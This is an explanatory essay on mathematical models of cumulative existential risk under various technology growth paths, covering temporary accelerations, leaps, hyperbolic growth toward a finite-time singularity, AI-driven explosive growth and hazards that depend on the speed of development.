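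Getting a protective technology early is different from making it improve faster. In the original example, a one-century head start for protective technology would lower X from 0.1 to about 0.06 and raise the probability of surviving forever to 94 percent. But a head start, like any other temporary burst of progress, would leave the exponents unchanged, so it couldn't save a civilization whose total was infinite.

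The usual objection is that protective work depends on general progress, so we can't do much of it in advance. Nobody could have tested defences against engineered pathogens before learning how pathogens work. Gan cites a similar argument by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. If so, slowing general progress would also slow protective work.

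Gan tests how far this changes the best time for a year-long pause devoted to safety research. If stronger models triple the productivity of that research by the end of the eighteen months, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If safety knowledge instead loses half its value as models change, the best start moves to about month two, but the benefit is negligible. Waiting helps noticeably only when both are true. The best start is then month nine, and the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent rather than 30.

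Early research does well in Gan's scenario partly because three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when the results of that research can still reduce nearly all of that hazard. The objection would be stronger if researchers learned little from early work about the systems that matter most. Gan assumes that half of the early work remains useful, but this is only a guess.

Gan reports that the AI Futures Project warns that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable. Some research makes AI both safer and more capable. A government that subsidized protective technology could therefore raise p as well as q. Under this model's assumptions, that would lower the chance of long-run survival if p rose by more than q.

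## Accelerations that end

Most accelerations end. A government closes a wartime research programme, or engineers use up the easy applications of a new invention, and progress returns to its old speed. If the burst gained a lead of L, technology at date t is what the baseline would have reached at t + L:

Ã(t) = A(t + L).

The permanent accelerations considered so far raised the path exponent k. A burst only adds L and doesn't change k, so it usually can't make a finite total infinite, or the reverse.

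If the hazard depends only on technology, cumulative risk can be added up by technology level. A burst changes the risk from only a bounded range of levels, and that risk is finite with or without the burst, so infinite cumulative risk stays infinite. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the same for a wide class of hazard functions when a planner chooses safety policy optimally.

This argument doesn't work when safety improves on its own schedule, because a burst then changes the risk at every later level too.

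### The ratio test

Suppose the ratio of the accelerated hazard to the baseline hazard at each date tends to a positive, finite limit R. After some date, the accelerated hazard always lies between R/2 and 2R times the baseline hazard, so the risk accumulated after that date lies between the same multiples of the baseline risk. The risk accumulated before that date is finite on both paths, so total risk is finite on one path if and only if it is finite on the other. This is the limit comparison test from calculus.

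For the hazard δ̄A^α(1+t)^(−b), the safety schedule cancels out of the ratio, which leaves

[A(t+L)/A(t)]^α.

On a power-law path this ratio equals ((1+t+L)/(1+t))^(αk), which tends to 1. On an exponential path it equals e^(αgL) at every date. Both limits are positive and finite, so a burst of limited length cannot change whether the total is finite on either kind of path. The same holds on any path where the proportional growth rate of technology settles at a finite value. It also holds when growth keeps alternating between booms and slumps, as long as the ratio stays between two positive bounds.

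The lead matters much more when technology grows exponentially. With α = 1 and k = 0.5, a one-century lead raises the hazard by 41 percent at first, by 5 percent after nine centuries and by 0.5 percent after ninety-nine. With exponential growth of 2 percent a year, the same lead multiplies every later hazard by 7.4. If safeguards improve by 3 percent a year regardless of technology and the starting hazard is 0.05 per century, the lead raises X from 0.05 to 0.37 and lowers the probability of surviving forever from 95 to 69 percent.

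### An exception with double-exponential growth

The ratio test fails if growth keeps speeding up without limit. Let technology follow the double-exponential path

A(t) = exp(e^(gt) − 1),

with g = 2 per century. Technology grows by 2 percent a year at the start, and the growth rate itself rises by 2 percent a year. On this path, a fixed lead in years becomes an ever larger lead in technology. A twenty-year lead puts technology at 1.6 times its baseline level at first, 38 times after a century, and more than 400 billion times after two centuries.

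For long-run survival to be possible on the baseline when α = 1, safety has to improve at a similar pace. Suppose the safety factor is exp(−c(e^(gt) − 1)), with c greater than 1. With a lead of L, the hazard is

δ̄ · exp[(e^(gL) − c)e^(gt) + c − 1].

If e^(gL) is less than c, the hazard falls toward zero and its total is finite. If e^(gL) equals c, the hazard stays constant, and if e^(gL) exceeds c, the hazard grows without limit. Civilization can therefore survive only if the lead L is shorter than ln(c)/g, which is about 20.3 years when c = 1.5.

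| Lead gained by the burst | Survival for ever |
|---|---|
| none | 97.7% |
| 10 years | 96.1% |
| 20 years | 84.0% |
| 21 years | 0 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't discuss this case, but working it out requires only elementary calculus. Conversely, if technology is protective and safeguards decay double-exponentially, a long enough burst can make an infinite total finite.

The exception requires safeguards such as treaties and courts to improve double-exponentially without any help from technology, which is implausible. If technology drove the improvement, the burst would speed up the safeguards as well, and the hazard would again depend on technology alone. No burst could then make a finite total infinite, however fast the baseline grew.

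### How much a leap changes survival

A burst can change the size of X even if it can't change whether X is finite. In an example that Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate, the present hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. It is rising by 2 percent a year along with technology, and it starts to fall about 25 years from now. The probability of surviving forever, counted from today, is about 65 percent.

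Suppose technology jumps ten years ahead overnight, which amounts to a 22 percent rise. The hazard also jumps by 22 percent, but civilization has skipped a decade of risk. With t in years, that decade would have added

0.001 · ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

to cumulative risk. Removing it multiplies the probability of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. On the graph of the hazard, the leap cuts out a ten-year slice and moves everything after it to the left.

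This is a small gain for such an extreme change. Halving the hazard for the next eighteen years, with no change in technology, would reduce risk by the same amount. In a more realistic burst, technology might cross the same range at double speed, taking five years instead of ten. That would remove only half as much risk as the leap, unless the prospect of faster growth also led to stricter safety policy. The gain also depends on when the leap happens, since skipping the most dangerous years removes the most risk.

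With a fixed safety schedule, a leap can do harm. Take the earlier counterexample, where α = 1, b = 2, k = 0.5 and the hazard starts at 0.05 per century. If technology leaps one century ahead at the start, cumulative risk becomes

X = 0.05 · ∫₀^∞ (2+t)^0.5 (1+t)^(−2) dt = 0.05 · [√2 + ln(1+√2)] ≈ 0.115.

The leap adds about 0.015 to a cumulative risk of 0.100, lowering the probability of surviving forever from 90.5 to 89.2 percent. Risk rises because civilization still has to live through every year of immature safeguards, now with more dangerous technology. If the leap happened nine centuries later, it would add only about 0.0005, because safeguards would be far better and a century's lead would be a much smaller proportional gain in technology.

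The next table compares this civilization with a second one that has the same baseline hazard at every date. In the second civilization, only technology affects the hazard, with α = −3 and no safety schedule.

| Leap at the start | Fixed safety schedule (α = 1, b = 2) | Technology alone (α = −3, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 10 years | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| 100 years | 89.2% | 93.2% |
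| 1,000 years | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| 10,000 years | 59.6% | 99.0% |

The two civilizations have indistinguishable baseline hazards, but a leap harms one and helps the other. To predict a leap's effect, we therefore need to know why the hazard is falling.

For hazards of the form δ̄A^α(1+t)^(−b), a leap lowers a finite total hazard if α is negative and raises it if α is positive. How much it does so also depends on the other exponents. Even the leap of 10,000 years leaves the first civilization with a good chance of surviving forever, whereas permanently raising k from 0.5 to 1 would eliminate that chance.

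### Boosts that fade and proportional rises

A boost to technology counts as a temporary acceleration only if the lead lasts. Suppose technology jumps by 22 percent today, as in the ten-year leap, but then almost stalls until the baseline catches up a decade later. Civilization spends those ten years at a hazard of about 0.122 percent a year instead of rising to it gradually. After that, the hazard is the same as on the baseline, so no slice disappears from the graph. The boost adds about 0.001 to cumulative risk and lowers the survival probability by about 0.07 percentage points.

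In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call such a change a temporary level effect and say its effect on cumulative risk is ambiguous. While it lasts, the boost adds risk if the higher level of technology is more dangerous than the baseline, and reduces risk if it is safer. The boost could therefore help a civilization that had already passed its most dangerous level of technology.

Technology could also stay a fixed proportion above its baseline forever, with Ã(t) = m·A(t). If the baseline is exponential, this is the same as jumping forward in time. At 2 percent growth, doubling technology puts civilization about 35 years ahead. On a power-law path with k = 1, the lead from doubling is one century at first and ten centuries by year 900. Technology on this path passes through every later level at twice the baseline speed, so the doubling counts as a permanent acceleration.

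Raising technology by a constant factor m multiplies the hazard by m^α at every date, which doesn't change whether the cumulative hazard is finite. On a power-law path, even an acceleration whose lead grows forever can't change this unless it raises the exponent k.

On other paths, a proportional rise can add risk even when a temporary acceleration would reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a baseline on which technology almost stagnates for a very long time, then grows exponentially and soon reaches the level where the hazard starts to fall. A proportional rise at the start makes the whole period of near-stagnation more dangerous and saves only a little time once exponential growth begins.

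Suppose technology stays near level 1 for a thousand years, with a hazard of 0.05 per century, and then grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard is proportional to technology until well past level 2. Doubling technology for that whole millennium raises the cumulative risk over the period from 0.5 to 1. When growth resumes, civilization is 35 years ahead, which avoids only 0.025 of risk. Total cumulative risk therefore rises by 0.475, and the probability of surviving forever falls by 38 percent.

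If technology instead leapt to level 2 and then grew as the baseline does beyond that level, cumulative risk would be 0.525 lower, because civilization would skip the stagnant millennium. Both changes start by doubling technology, but only this one removes whatever was holding progress back.

### Advancing progress and the end of humanity

Even a permanent lead may not be worth having, as Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research institute Forethought. He imagines a burst that puts science, technology, culture and moral norms one year ahead. If life is generally improving, people at each later date are better off than they would have been, which economists usually count as a lasting benefit. But Ord points out that humanity will end one day, and that the value of the burst depends on whether it makes that end come sooner.

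Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, treats the value of the future as the area under a curve v(t), the value humanity achieves at each moment. If humanity ends at date T, the total is

V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt.

If the end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, advancing progress by a short time L replaces a period at today's quality of life with one at the final quality. This changes the total value by about L·[v(T) − v(0)]. If a fatal invention or the exhaustion of resources ends humanity, the end may also come earlier by L. Humanity then simply loses a period at today's quality, worth about L·v(0). Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the later tracks sooner but hears one fewer in total.

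If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a one-year advance gains the value of nine present years if the date of the end is fixed and loses the value of one if it isn't. A 10 percent chance that the date is fixed is then enough to break even. The argument also assumes that the present is good on balance. For someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals makes today's world bad on balance, skipping a year of it would be a gain in itself.

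Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He objects that historians and economists judge progress by its effects on people's lives, which can't show whether it also shortens humanity's future, but he doesn't conclude that progress is bad. He thinks models with an infinite future hide the problem because there are always more good years to bring forward, which he likens to a Ponzi scheme. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a civilization that avoids every human-made catastrophe is eventually destroyed by a natural one, so the time of its end is roughly fixed.

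The hazard rate allows for a case between Ord's two, and Ord recommends modelling such cases. When danger depends only on technology, a leap shifts the hazard curve to the left and removes its first part. In the earlier case with α = 1 and k = 1, where catastrophe is eventually certain, it becomes more likely than not after about 436 years without a leap and about 363 years with a one-century leap. The leap brings the median date of catastrophe forward by 73 years, not a hundred, because civilization skips a century of risk.

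We can also work out when a small leap is worthwhile under this kind of hazard. Let W be the expected value of the future, weighting each moment by the probability of surviving to it. A leap of length L gives up L·v(0) of present value, but removes a chance L·δ(0) of losing everything. It therefore raises the expected value if

δ(0)·W > v(0).

At a hazard of 0.05 per century, or 1 in 2,000 per year, the expected future has to be worth more than 2,000 years at today's quality. If neither the hazard nor the quality of life ever changes, it is worth exactly 2,000 such years, because a leap between identical years changes nothing.

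A long future easily meets this condition. Ord writes that most species in humanity's position could expect about another million years. Over that time, the 0.7-percentage-point gain in survival from the ten-year leap would be worth about 7,000 years of average quality. Reaching better times ten years early is worth at most ten years at the final quality, so the effect on survival matters more unless the final years are hundreds of times better than the average. It also matters more when it is harmful. With the fixed safety schedule, the one-century leap lowers the chance of survival by 1.3 percentage points, a loss of about 13,000 years of average quality.

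These comparisons assume that the burst advances everything that affects the hazard or the quality of life, except the fixed safety schedule. Ord expects a lead to last if all of civilization advances together. If only some fields advance, he expects the others to hold them back, which could shrink or erase the lead. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, that could turn a gain of 0.7 percentage points into a small loss.

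## Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

On every path considered so far, technology grows forever but has a finite level at each date. In some models of economic growth and of AI, technology instead reaches an infinite level after a few decades or even a few years, which is called a finite-time singularity. Infinite technology is impossible, but these models matter for cumulative risk because in them a civilization can pass through ever more dangerous levels in ever less time.

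### The growth law

Suppose technology advances at the speed

Ȧ = sA^(1+ε),

where s is a constant and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. The proportional growth rate is sA^ε. If ε is zero, that rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, growth speeds up as technology advances.

To solve the equation, we can follow A^(−ε) instead of A. It falls at the constant rate sε, so it reaches zero, and technology reaches infinity, at the date

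t* = 1/(sεA₀^ε),

where A₀ is the starting level. Until then,

A(t) = [sε(t* − t)]^(−1/ε).

Technology here is a power of the time remaining until it reaches infinity, rather than of the time elapsed, as on the earlier power-law paths. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

With A₀ = 1, s = 2 per century and ε = 0.5, technology initially grows by 2 percent a year, and t* is one century away. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into the century. Technology reaches level 100 after 90 years, when it is growing by 20 percent a year, and level 10,000 after 99 years.

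Weaker feedback delays the singularity. With the same starting growth rate and ε = 0.01, the singularity would be 5,000 years away, and growth would look almost exactly exponential for the first few centuries.

### Cumulative risk before the singularity

The condition for finite risk on this path isn't one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results, but it follows from adding up risk by technology level, as before. With the hazard δ̄A^α and a starting level of 1, the risk up to t* is

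X = (δ̄/s) ∫₁^∞ A^(α−ε−1) dA.

This is finite if and only if α is less than ε, in which case

X = δ̄/[s(ε − α)].

The cumulative hazard can therefore be finite even when the hazard rises with technology, because the growth ends at t*. On a path that continues forever, this is impossible without a safety schedule.

In the example, with a starting hazard of 0.05 per century and α = 0.25, each doubling of technology raises the hazard by 19 percent but takes 29 percent less time than the one before, so it adds 16 percent less risk. The total risk up to t* is 0.1, which gives a probability of about 90 percent of surviving to t*. With α = 0.5, the higher hazard exactly offsets the shorter time. Every doubling then adds about 0.017, and the total is infinite because there are infinitely many doublings.

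That infinite total builds up very late. The probability of surviving to date t is (1−t)^0.05, which is still about 33 percent one second before the singularity, when technology would be about 10^19 times its starting level. Catastrophe is certain in this case only if the equation holds all the way to the singularity.

The condition α < ε also applies to the earlier paths. A power-law path with exponent k has speed kA^(1−1/k), so its ε is −1/k and the condition becomes −αk > 1. Exponential growth has ε = 0, so its total is finite only if α is negative. The higher ε is, the more steeply danger can rise with technology before the total becomes infinite. In the example with α = 0.5, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces the total from infinity to 0.1. Doubling s instead would bring the singularity forward by fifty years, but the total would still be infinite.

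A safety schedule that depends on calendar time can't change the condition, because too little time passes. If the hazard also falls as (1+t)^(−b) with b = 2, safety improves only fourfold in the century before t*. With α = 0.25, this cuts X from 0.1 to about 0.04. With α = 0.5, the total is still infinite, since a quarter of an infinite total is infinite. The same holds for any larger b and for safeguards that improve exponentially. To make the total finite, they would have to bring the hazard to zero by t*.

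All of this assumes that fast development isn't dangerous in itself.

### When growth stops

A finite total hazard up to t* doesn't determine the chance of survival afterwards, because the equation has no solution beyond that date. In reality growth would slow or stop at some finite level, and civilization would then face the hazard at that level.

The table shows the risk accumulated on the way to various levels in the example, and the hazard at level 100.

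| Technology exponent α | X up to level 100 | X up to level 10,000 | X up to t* | Hazard per century at level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.230 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 4.95 | infinite | 5 |

If growth stops at a finite level, the risk on the way up is finite whatever the value of α. When α is below ε, the highest levels add little of that risk, so it hardly matters whether growth stops at level 100 or 10,000. When α is above ε, most of the risk comes near the top. With α = 1, the probability of surviving the climb is 64 percent if growth stops at level 100, but less than 1 percent if it stops at 10,000.

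As in the earlier examples where danger depended only on technology, the faster climb is safer overall but brings the danger sooner. With α = 1 and steady growth of 2 percent a year, technology would take 230 years to reach level 100, and only 8 percent of civilizations would survive that long. After 90 years, though, the slower civilization would have reached level 6 and would have an 88 percent chance of having survived, compared with 64 percent for the faster one.

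The larger problem comes after growth stops. At level 100 with α = 1, the hazard is 5 percent a year. Nine years at that level add as much risk as the whole climb, and if the hazard doesn't fall, catastrophe becomes more likely than not within another 14 years. To limit the later risk to 0.45, the same as during the climb, civilization would have to cut the hazard by roughly 11 percent a year, starting when growth stopped.

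A safety schedule matters again at this point because it has unlimited time to work. With b = 2 throughout, the climb to level 100 adds 0.16 to the cumulative hazard, and the period afterwards adds 2.63. The total is finite, and the probability of surviving forever is about 6 percent. Nearly all the risk comes from reaching a dangerous level long before safeguards are ready for it.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

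The world economy has arguably grown hyperbolically in the past. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably meant the date as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and the growth rate has since fallen by half.

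Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined this question using gross world product, the total output of the world economy. His series runs from 10,000 BCE, when he puts output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. The early figures are rough because they are population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income.

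Roodman built a model in which output follows a growth law like the one above but also suffers random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects persist. He then estimated its parameters from the data and simulated 10,000 futures starting in 2019. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but the chance that output never became infinite was practically zero.

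His projections of $500 trillion for 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion for the start of 2046 imply that ε is about 0.56. If output were the right measure of technology, a hazard that rose more slowly than output to the power 0.56 would add up to a finite total before the singularity. But growth has been slower than this curve implies. A smooth path with that exponent that reached infinity in 2047 would have grown by about 6 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing less than 4 percent a year.

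Roodman found a similar problem when he fitted the model to the data before each date and compared the next observation with the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was in the top tenth of the simulated outcomes, while the four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results should have been scattered at random. The fit over twelve thousand years is impressive, but the model does not capture how abrupt the Industrial Revolution was or how steady recent growth has been.

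### Why growth might speed up again

Roodman gives an example of how growth can accelerate itself. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it invests enough to double all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. With four times as much to invest, the economy can then triple all four, and output rises ninefold. This acceleration wouldn't happen if technology stayed fixed.

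*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a later Open Philanthropy report, attributes the recent steadiness of growth to the loop breaking around 1880. Until then, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, but afterwards families had fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore the loop if output could buy machines that match people at research and other work. Davidson concluded that explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30 percent a year, is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. He also reports a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year for the rest of the century, though they were not asked about advanced AI.

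In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) work out how much automation this would take. In a version of a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, output is proportional to AK^c, where A is technology, K is capital and c is the share of production that depends on capital. The growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β)K^ξ, where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find and ξ measures how much capital helps to find them.

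If capital grows in proportion to output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−c)). Substituting this into the growth rate gives the growth law above, with

ε = ξ/(1−c) − β.

Technology, capital and output all reach infinity at a finite date if this quantity is positive. If it is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is negative, growth is slower than exponential unless the population grows.

The result depends heavily on whether AI automates production as well as research. Trammell and Korinek cite an economy-wide estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort is a third as powerful as the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. If AI automated research alone, ξ would be β/3. With capital's share of production at its usual third, ε would be −β/2, so there would be no singularity. If AI also automated production, leaving a 5 percent share for land and other natural resources, ξ/(1−c)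 would be more than six times β, and growth would be hyperbolic.

Full automation does not always lead to a singularity. If machines do all the work but technology keeps growing at a constant rate, output grows double-exponentially and stays finite at every date. A hazard that rises with output then adds up to infinity over time, as it does on any other path that continues forever.

More recent work studies several research sectors at once. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy where progress in one sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In what they describe as a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces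 a singularity within six years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists measuring a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes such economic feedbacks as future work.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study software alone. They use an exponent of ε = 0.39, from central estimates by Chan and colleagues. If software quality starts out doubling about every four and a half months, it becomes infinite after about 17 months. On that path, a hazard starting at 0.05 per century with α = 0.25 would total only 0.002 before the singularity, because so little time passes. With α = 0.4, the total would be infinite. Li and colleagues say their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

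They also let improvements arrive at random times. This makes the date of the singularity uncertain but doesn't change the threshold, so growth still diverges for any positive ε and never for a negative one. If we can't rule out values of ε just above zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to come.

### Delays and physical limits

In practice, people and firms need time to adopt an improvement. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay before new software contributes to research, however short, prevents the singularity. Growth becomes double-exponential instead, so the condition α < ε no longer protects us. But a week's delay would make little difference while technology took months to double, so it would hardly change the risk of reaching level 100.

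Resources also limit growth. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away, since humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But hyperbolic growth would close that gap quickly. If energy use rose in proportion to technology in the example with ε = 0.5, it would equal the rate of incoming sunlight about 17 months before t*. By then, with α = 1, cumulative risk would be about 3.5 and the probability of survival about 3 percent.

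Civilization may not stabilize after reaching such a limit. When Roodman added natural resources to one of his simulations and let economic activity deplete them, output rose sharply and then collapsed. He doesn't regard this as a forecast, partly because people would change their behaviour as resources ran out. But he takes the tendency toward either explosion or collapse as a sign that the human future is unstable.

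### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this requires acceleration to continue over a very wide range, and that a period of rapid growth is poor evidence that it will. World population once grew hyperbolically, but demographers now expect it to level off. He thinks advocates of an intelligence explosion need much stronger evidence than they have, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible.

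One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove this problem, because the easiest discoveries would already have been made.

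Trammell and Korinek use the same history of computer chips to reach a more favourable conclusion. The research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips, which suggests that each doubling of efficiency requires only about 15 percent more research effort to keep progress at the same rate. If chips did the research, each doubling of their efficiency would double the effort, and progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Under the economy-wide estimate, by contrast, each doubling requires eight times the effort. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on whether the extra research capacity from each advance is enough to make up for falling research productivity. The chip estimate may overstate the returns to research, since it assumes that the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere.

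Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer with an estimate from one industry. If a process has ten equally long steps and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. New factories, power plants and mines take time to build, and one slow step can hold back everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough, but nobody yet knows whether it will. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues point out that such figures don't measure useful research effort or the exponent ε.

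Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. If he is right, an intelligence explosion is less likely, and so is a steep rise in danger with computing power. If the hazard depended on performance, and performance rose only with the logarithm of computing power, the hazard would rise more slowly than any positive power of computing power. If computing power still grew hyperbolically, cumulative risk up to the singularity would then be finite for every positive ε.

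## When danger comes from the speed of development

So far the hazard has depended on how advanced technology is, and sometimes on the date, but not on how fast technology is advancing. Some catastrophes, however, would come from discovery itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as examples a frontier virology lab and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. If most of the danger comes from such experiments, a world that stops experimenting may be nearly safe, and there is less reason to hurry past the present stage of technology.

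### The objection that a halt would be safe

In 2019, Aschenbrenner posted his first draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter asked what would happen if growth halted for a thousand years. In the draft's model, the hazard would stay at a fixed level and the risk would keep adding up. The commenter expected the hazard to drop close to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Toby Ord had put the chance of a human-made existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 19 percent. The commenter removed the risks that depend on future inventions, such as unaligned AI, and was left with 0.3 to 4 percent.

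One reply was that even 1 percent per century would end civilization eventually. The commenter conceded that "near zero" was too strong, but still thought the model needed a lower hazard after a halt. Another participant pointed out that Ord's estimate covers a whole century, including inventions that are decades away. The current hazard might be only 1 percent per century, mostly from existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and halting growth might lower it to 0.8 percent. Both numbers were illustrations, and the 0.8 percent figure takes "most" to mean 80 percent.

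The two sides were measuring different things. A halt could prevent the inventions that account for most of Ord's 19 percent while barely changing the hazard on the day the halt began.

One commenter compared the problem to crossing a fixed distance in the rain. If the rain is falling, running keeps you drier because you spend less time in it, and standing still would soak you. If the drops hang motionless in the air, you hit the same number at any speed, and you stay dry if you don't move. State risk is like the falling rain, and transition risk is like the hanging drops.

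### Bostrom's urn and Jones's roulette

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where the black balls are inventions that might destroy civilization. The commenter in the 2019 thread pointed out that drawing faster doesn't change the chance that any given ball is black. Faster growth would then leave the total risk unchanged, since we would face the same dangers sooner.

Charles Jones built the same idea into an economic model in 2016, in which developing technology is like playing Russian roulette. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard in that model, before any safety policy, as

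δ = δ̄Ȧ/A.

The hazard is proportional to the growth rate of technology, so every doubling of technology carries the same risk however long it takes. When technology has grown by a factor of m, the probability of having survived is m^(−δ̄).

Suppose δ̄ is 0.05, which in this formula is a risk per unit of log technology, not per century. Each doubling of technology then carries a 3.4 percent chance of catastrophe, and civilization has a 50 percent chance of surviving a millionfold rise. That rise takes about 690 years at 2 percent growth and half as long at 4 percent, but the chance of surviving it is the same at both rates.

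If technology grows without limit, the probability of survival falls to zero no matter how fast or slowly it grows. Civilization can survive forever in this model only if it stops drawing. If it stopped at level 100, it would have a 79 percent chance of surviving forever, provided that the technology it already had was perfectly safe.

### The speed exponent

To cover both kinds of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the level of technology and on its speed:

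δ = δ̄A^αȦ^ζ.

The speed exponent ζ (zeta) is zero or positive. If it is zero, speed doesn't matter and all risk is state risk. Jones's model has ζ = 1 and α = −1.

Adding up the risk by technology level, as before, gives

X = ∫ δ̄A^αȦ^(ζ−1) dA.

Doubling the speed over some range multiplies the hazard there by 2^ζ but halves the time spent there, so the risk from that range changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

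| Speed exponent ζ | Hazard at double speed | Risk from crossing the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, for any α and any range of technology levels, an acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

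They interpret each unit of A as one new technology. With ζ = 1, developing two technologies simultaneously is as dangerous as developing them one after the other. With ζ above 1, developing them simultaneously is more dangerous. This could happen if safety inspectors can supervise ten laboratories properly but not twenty, or if the effects of one new technology make an accident with another harder to contain. A value between 0 and 1 could describe a mixture of risks, some independent of speed and others proportional to it.

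If we count a new technology as a proportional rise in A instead, the same hazard becomes

δ = δ̄A^(α+ζ)(Ȧ/A)^ζ.

The sum α + ζ then shows whether later technologies are more dangerous to develop than earlier ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the growth rate has long been roughly constant, anyone who believes the hazard has risen must believe that α + ζ is positive. They say they chose this form mainly because it is simple and resembles their earlier one, and that their analysis is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

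### Minimum and maximum speeds

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't work out which power-law paths allow long-run survival under this hazard, but it takes only a substitution. On the path A = (1+t)^k, the speed is k(1+t)^(k−1), and the hazard becomes

δ(t) = δ̄k^ζ(1+t)^(k(α+ζ)−ζ).

By the convergence test, cumulative risk is finite if and only if

k(α+ζ) < ζ − 1,

and in that case

X = δ̄k^ζ/(ζ − 1 − k(α+ζ)).

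With ζ = 0, this is the earlier condition −αk > 1. The table gives the other cases.

| Sign of α + ζ | Speed exponent ζ | Speeds that give a finite X |
|---|---|---|
| positive | above 1 | k below (ζ−1)/(α+ζ) |
| positive | 1 or less | none |
| zero | above 1 | every k |
| zero | 1 or less | none |
| negative | 1 or more | every k above 0 |
| negative | below 1 | k above (1−ζ)/\|α+ζ\| |

A maximum speed exists only if speed is disproportionately dangerous and later technologies are more dangerous to develop. A minimum speed exists only if neither is true.

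Take ζ = 2 and α = 0, so that the hazard depends only on the square of the speed. The condition is then 2k < 1, or k < 1/2. We can check this directly. The speed falls as (1+t)^(k−1), so the hazard falls as (1+t)^(2k−2), and 2 − 2k exceeds 1 only when k < 1/2.

In the next table δ̄ is 0.05, the hazard per century when technology advances by one unit per century.

| Path exponent k | Level after 10,000 years | Cumulative risk X | Survival for ever |
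|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.006 | 99.4% |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 0.04 | 96.1% |
| 0.45 | 8.0 | 0.10 | 90.4% |
| 0.49 | 9.6 | 0.60 | 54.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | infinite | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | infinite | 0 |

These paths are very slow. At k = 0.45, technology would take 2.8 million years to reach level 100. With ζ above 1 and α = 0, civilization has to keep slowing down forever, because each new unit of technology adds less risk than the one before only if it takes longer to develop.

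Faster growth is compatible with long-run survival only if later technologies become safer to develop. On an exponential path, X is finite only if α + ζ is negative. With ζ = 2, α must be below −2.

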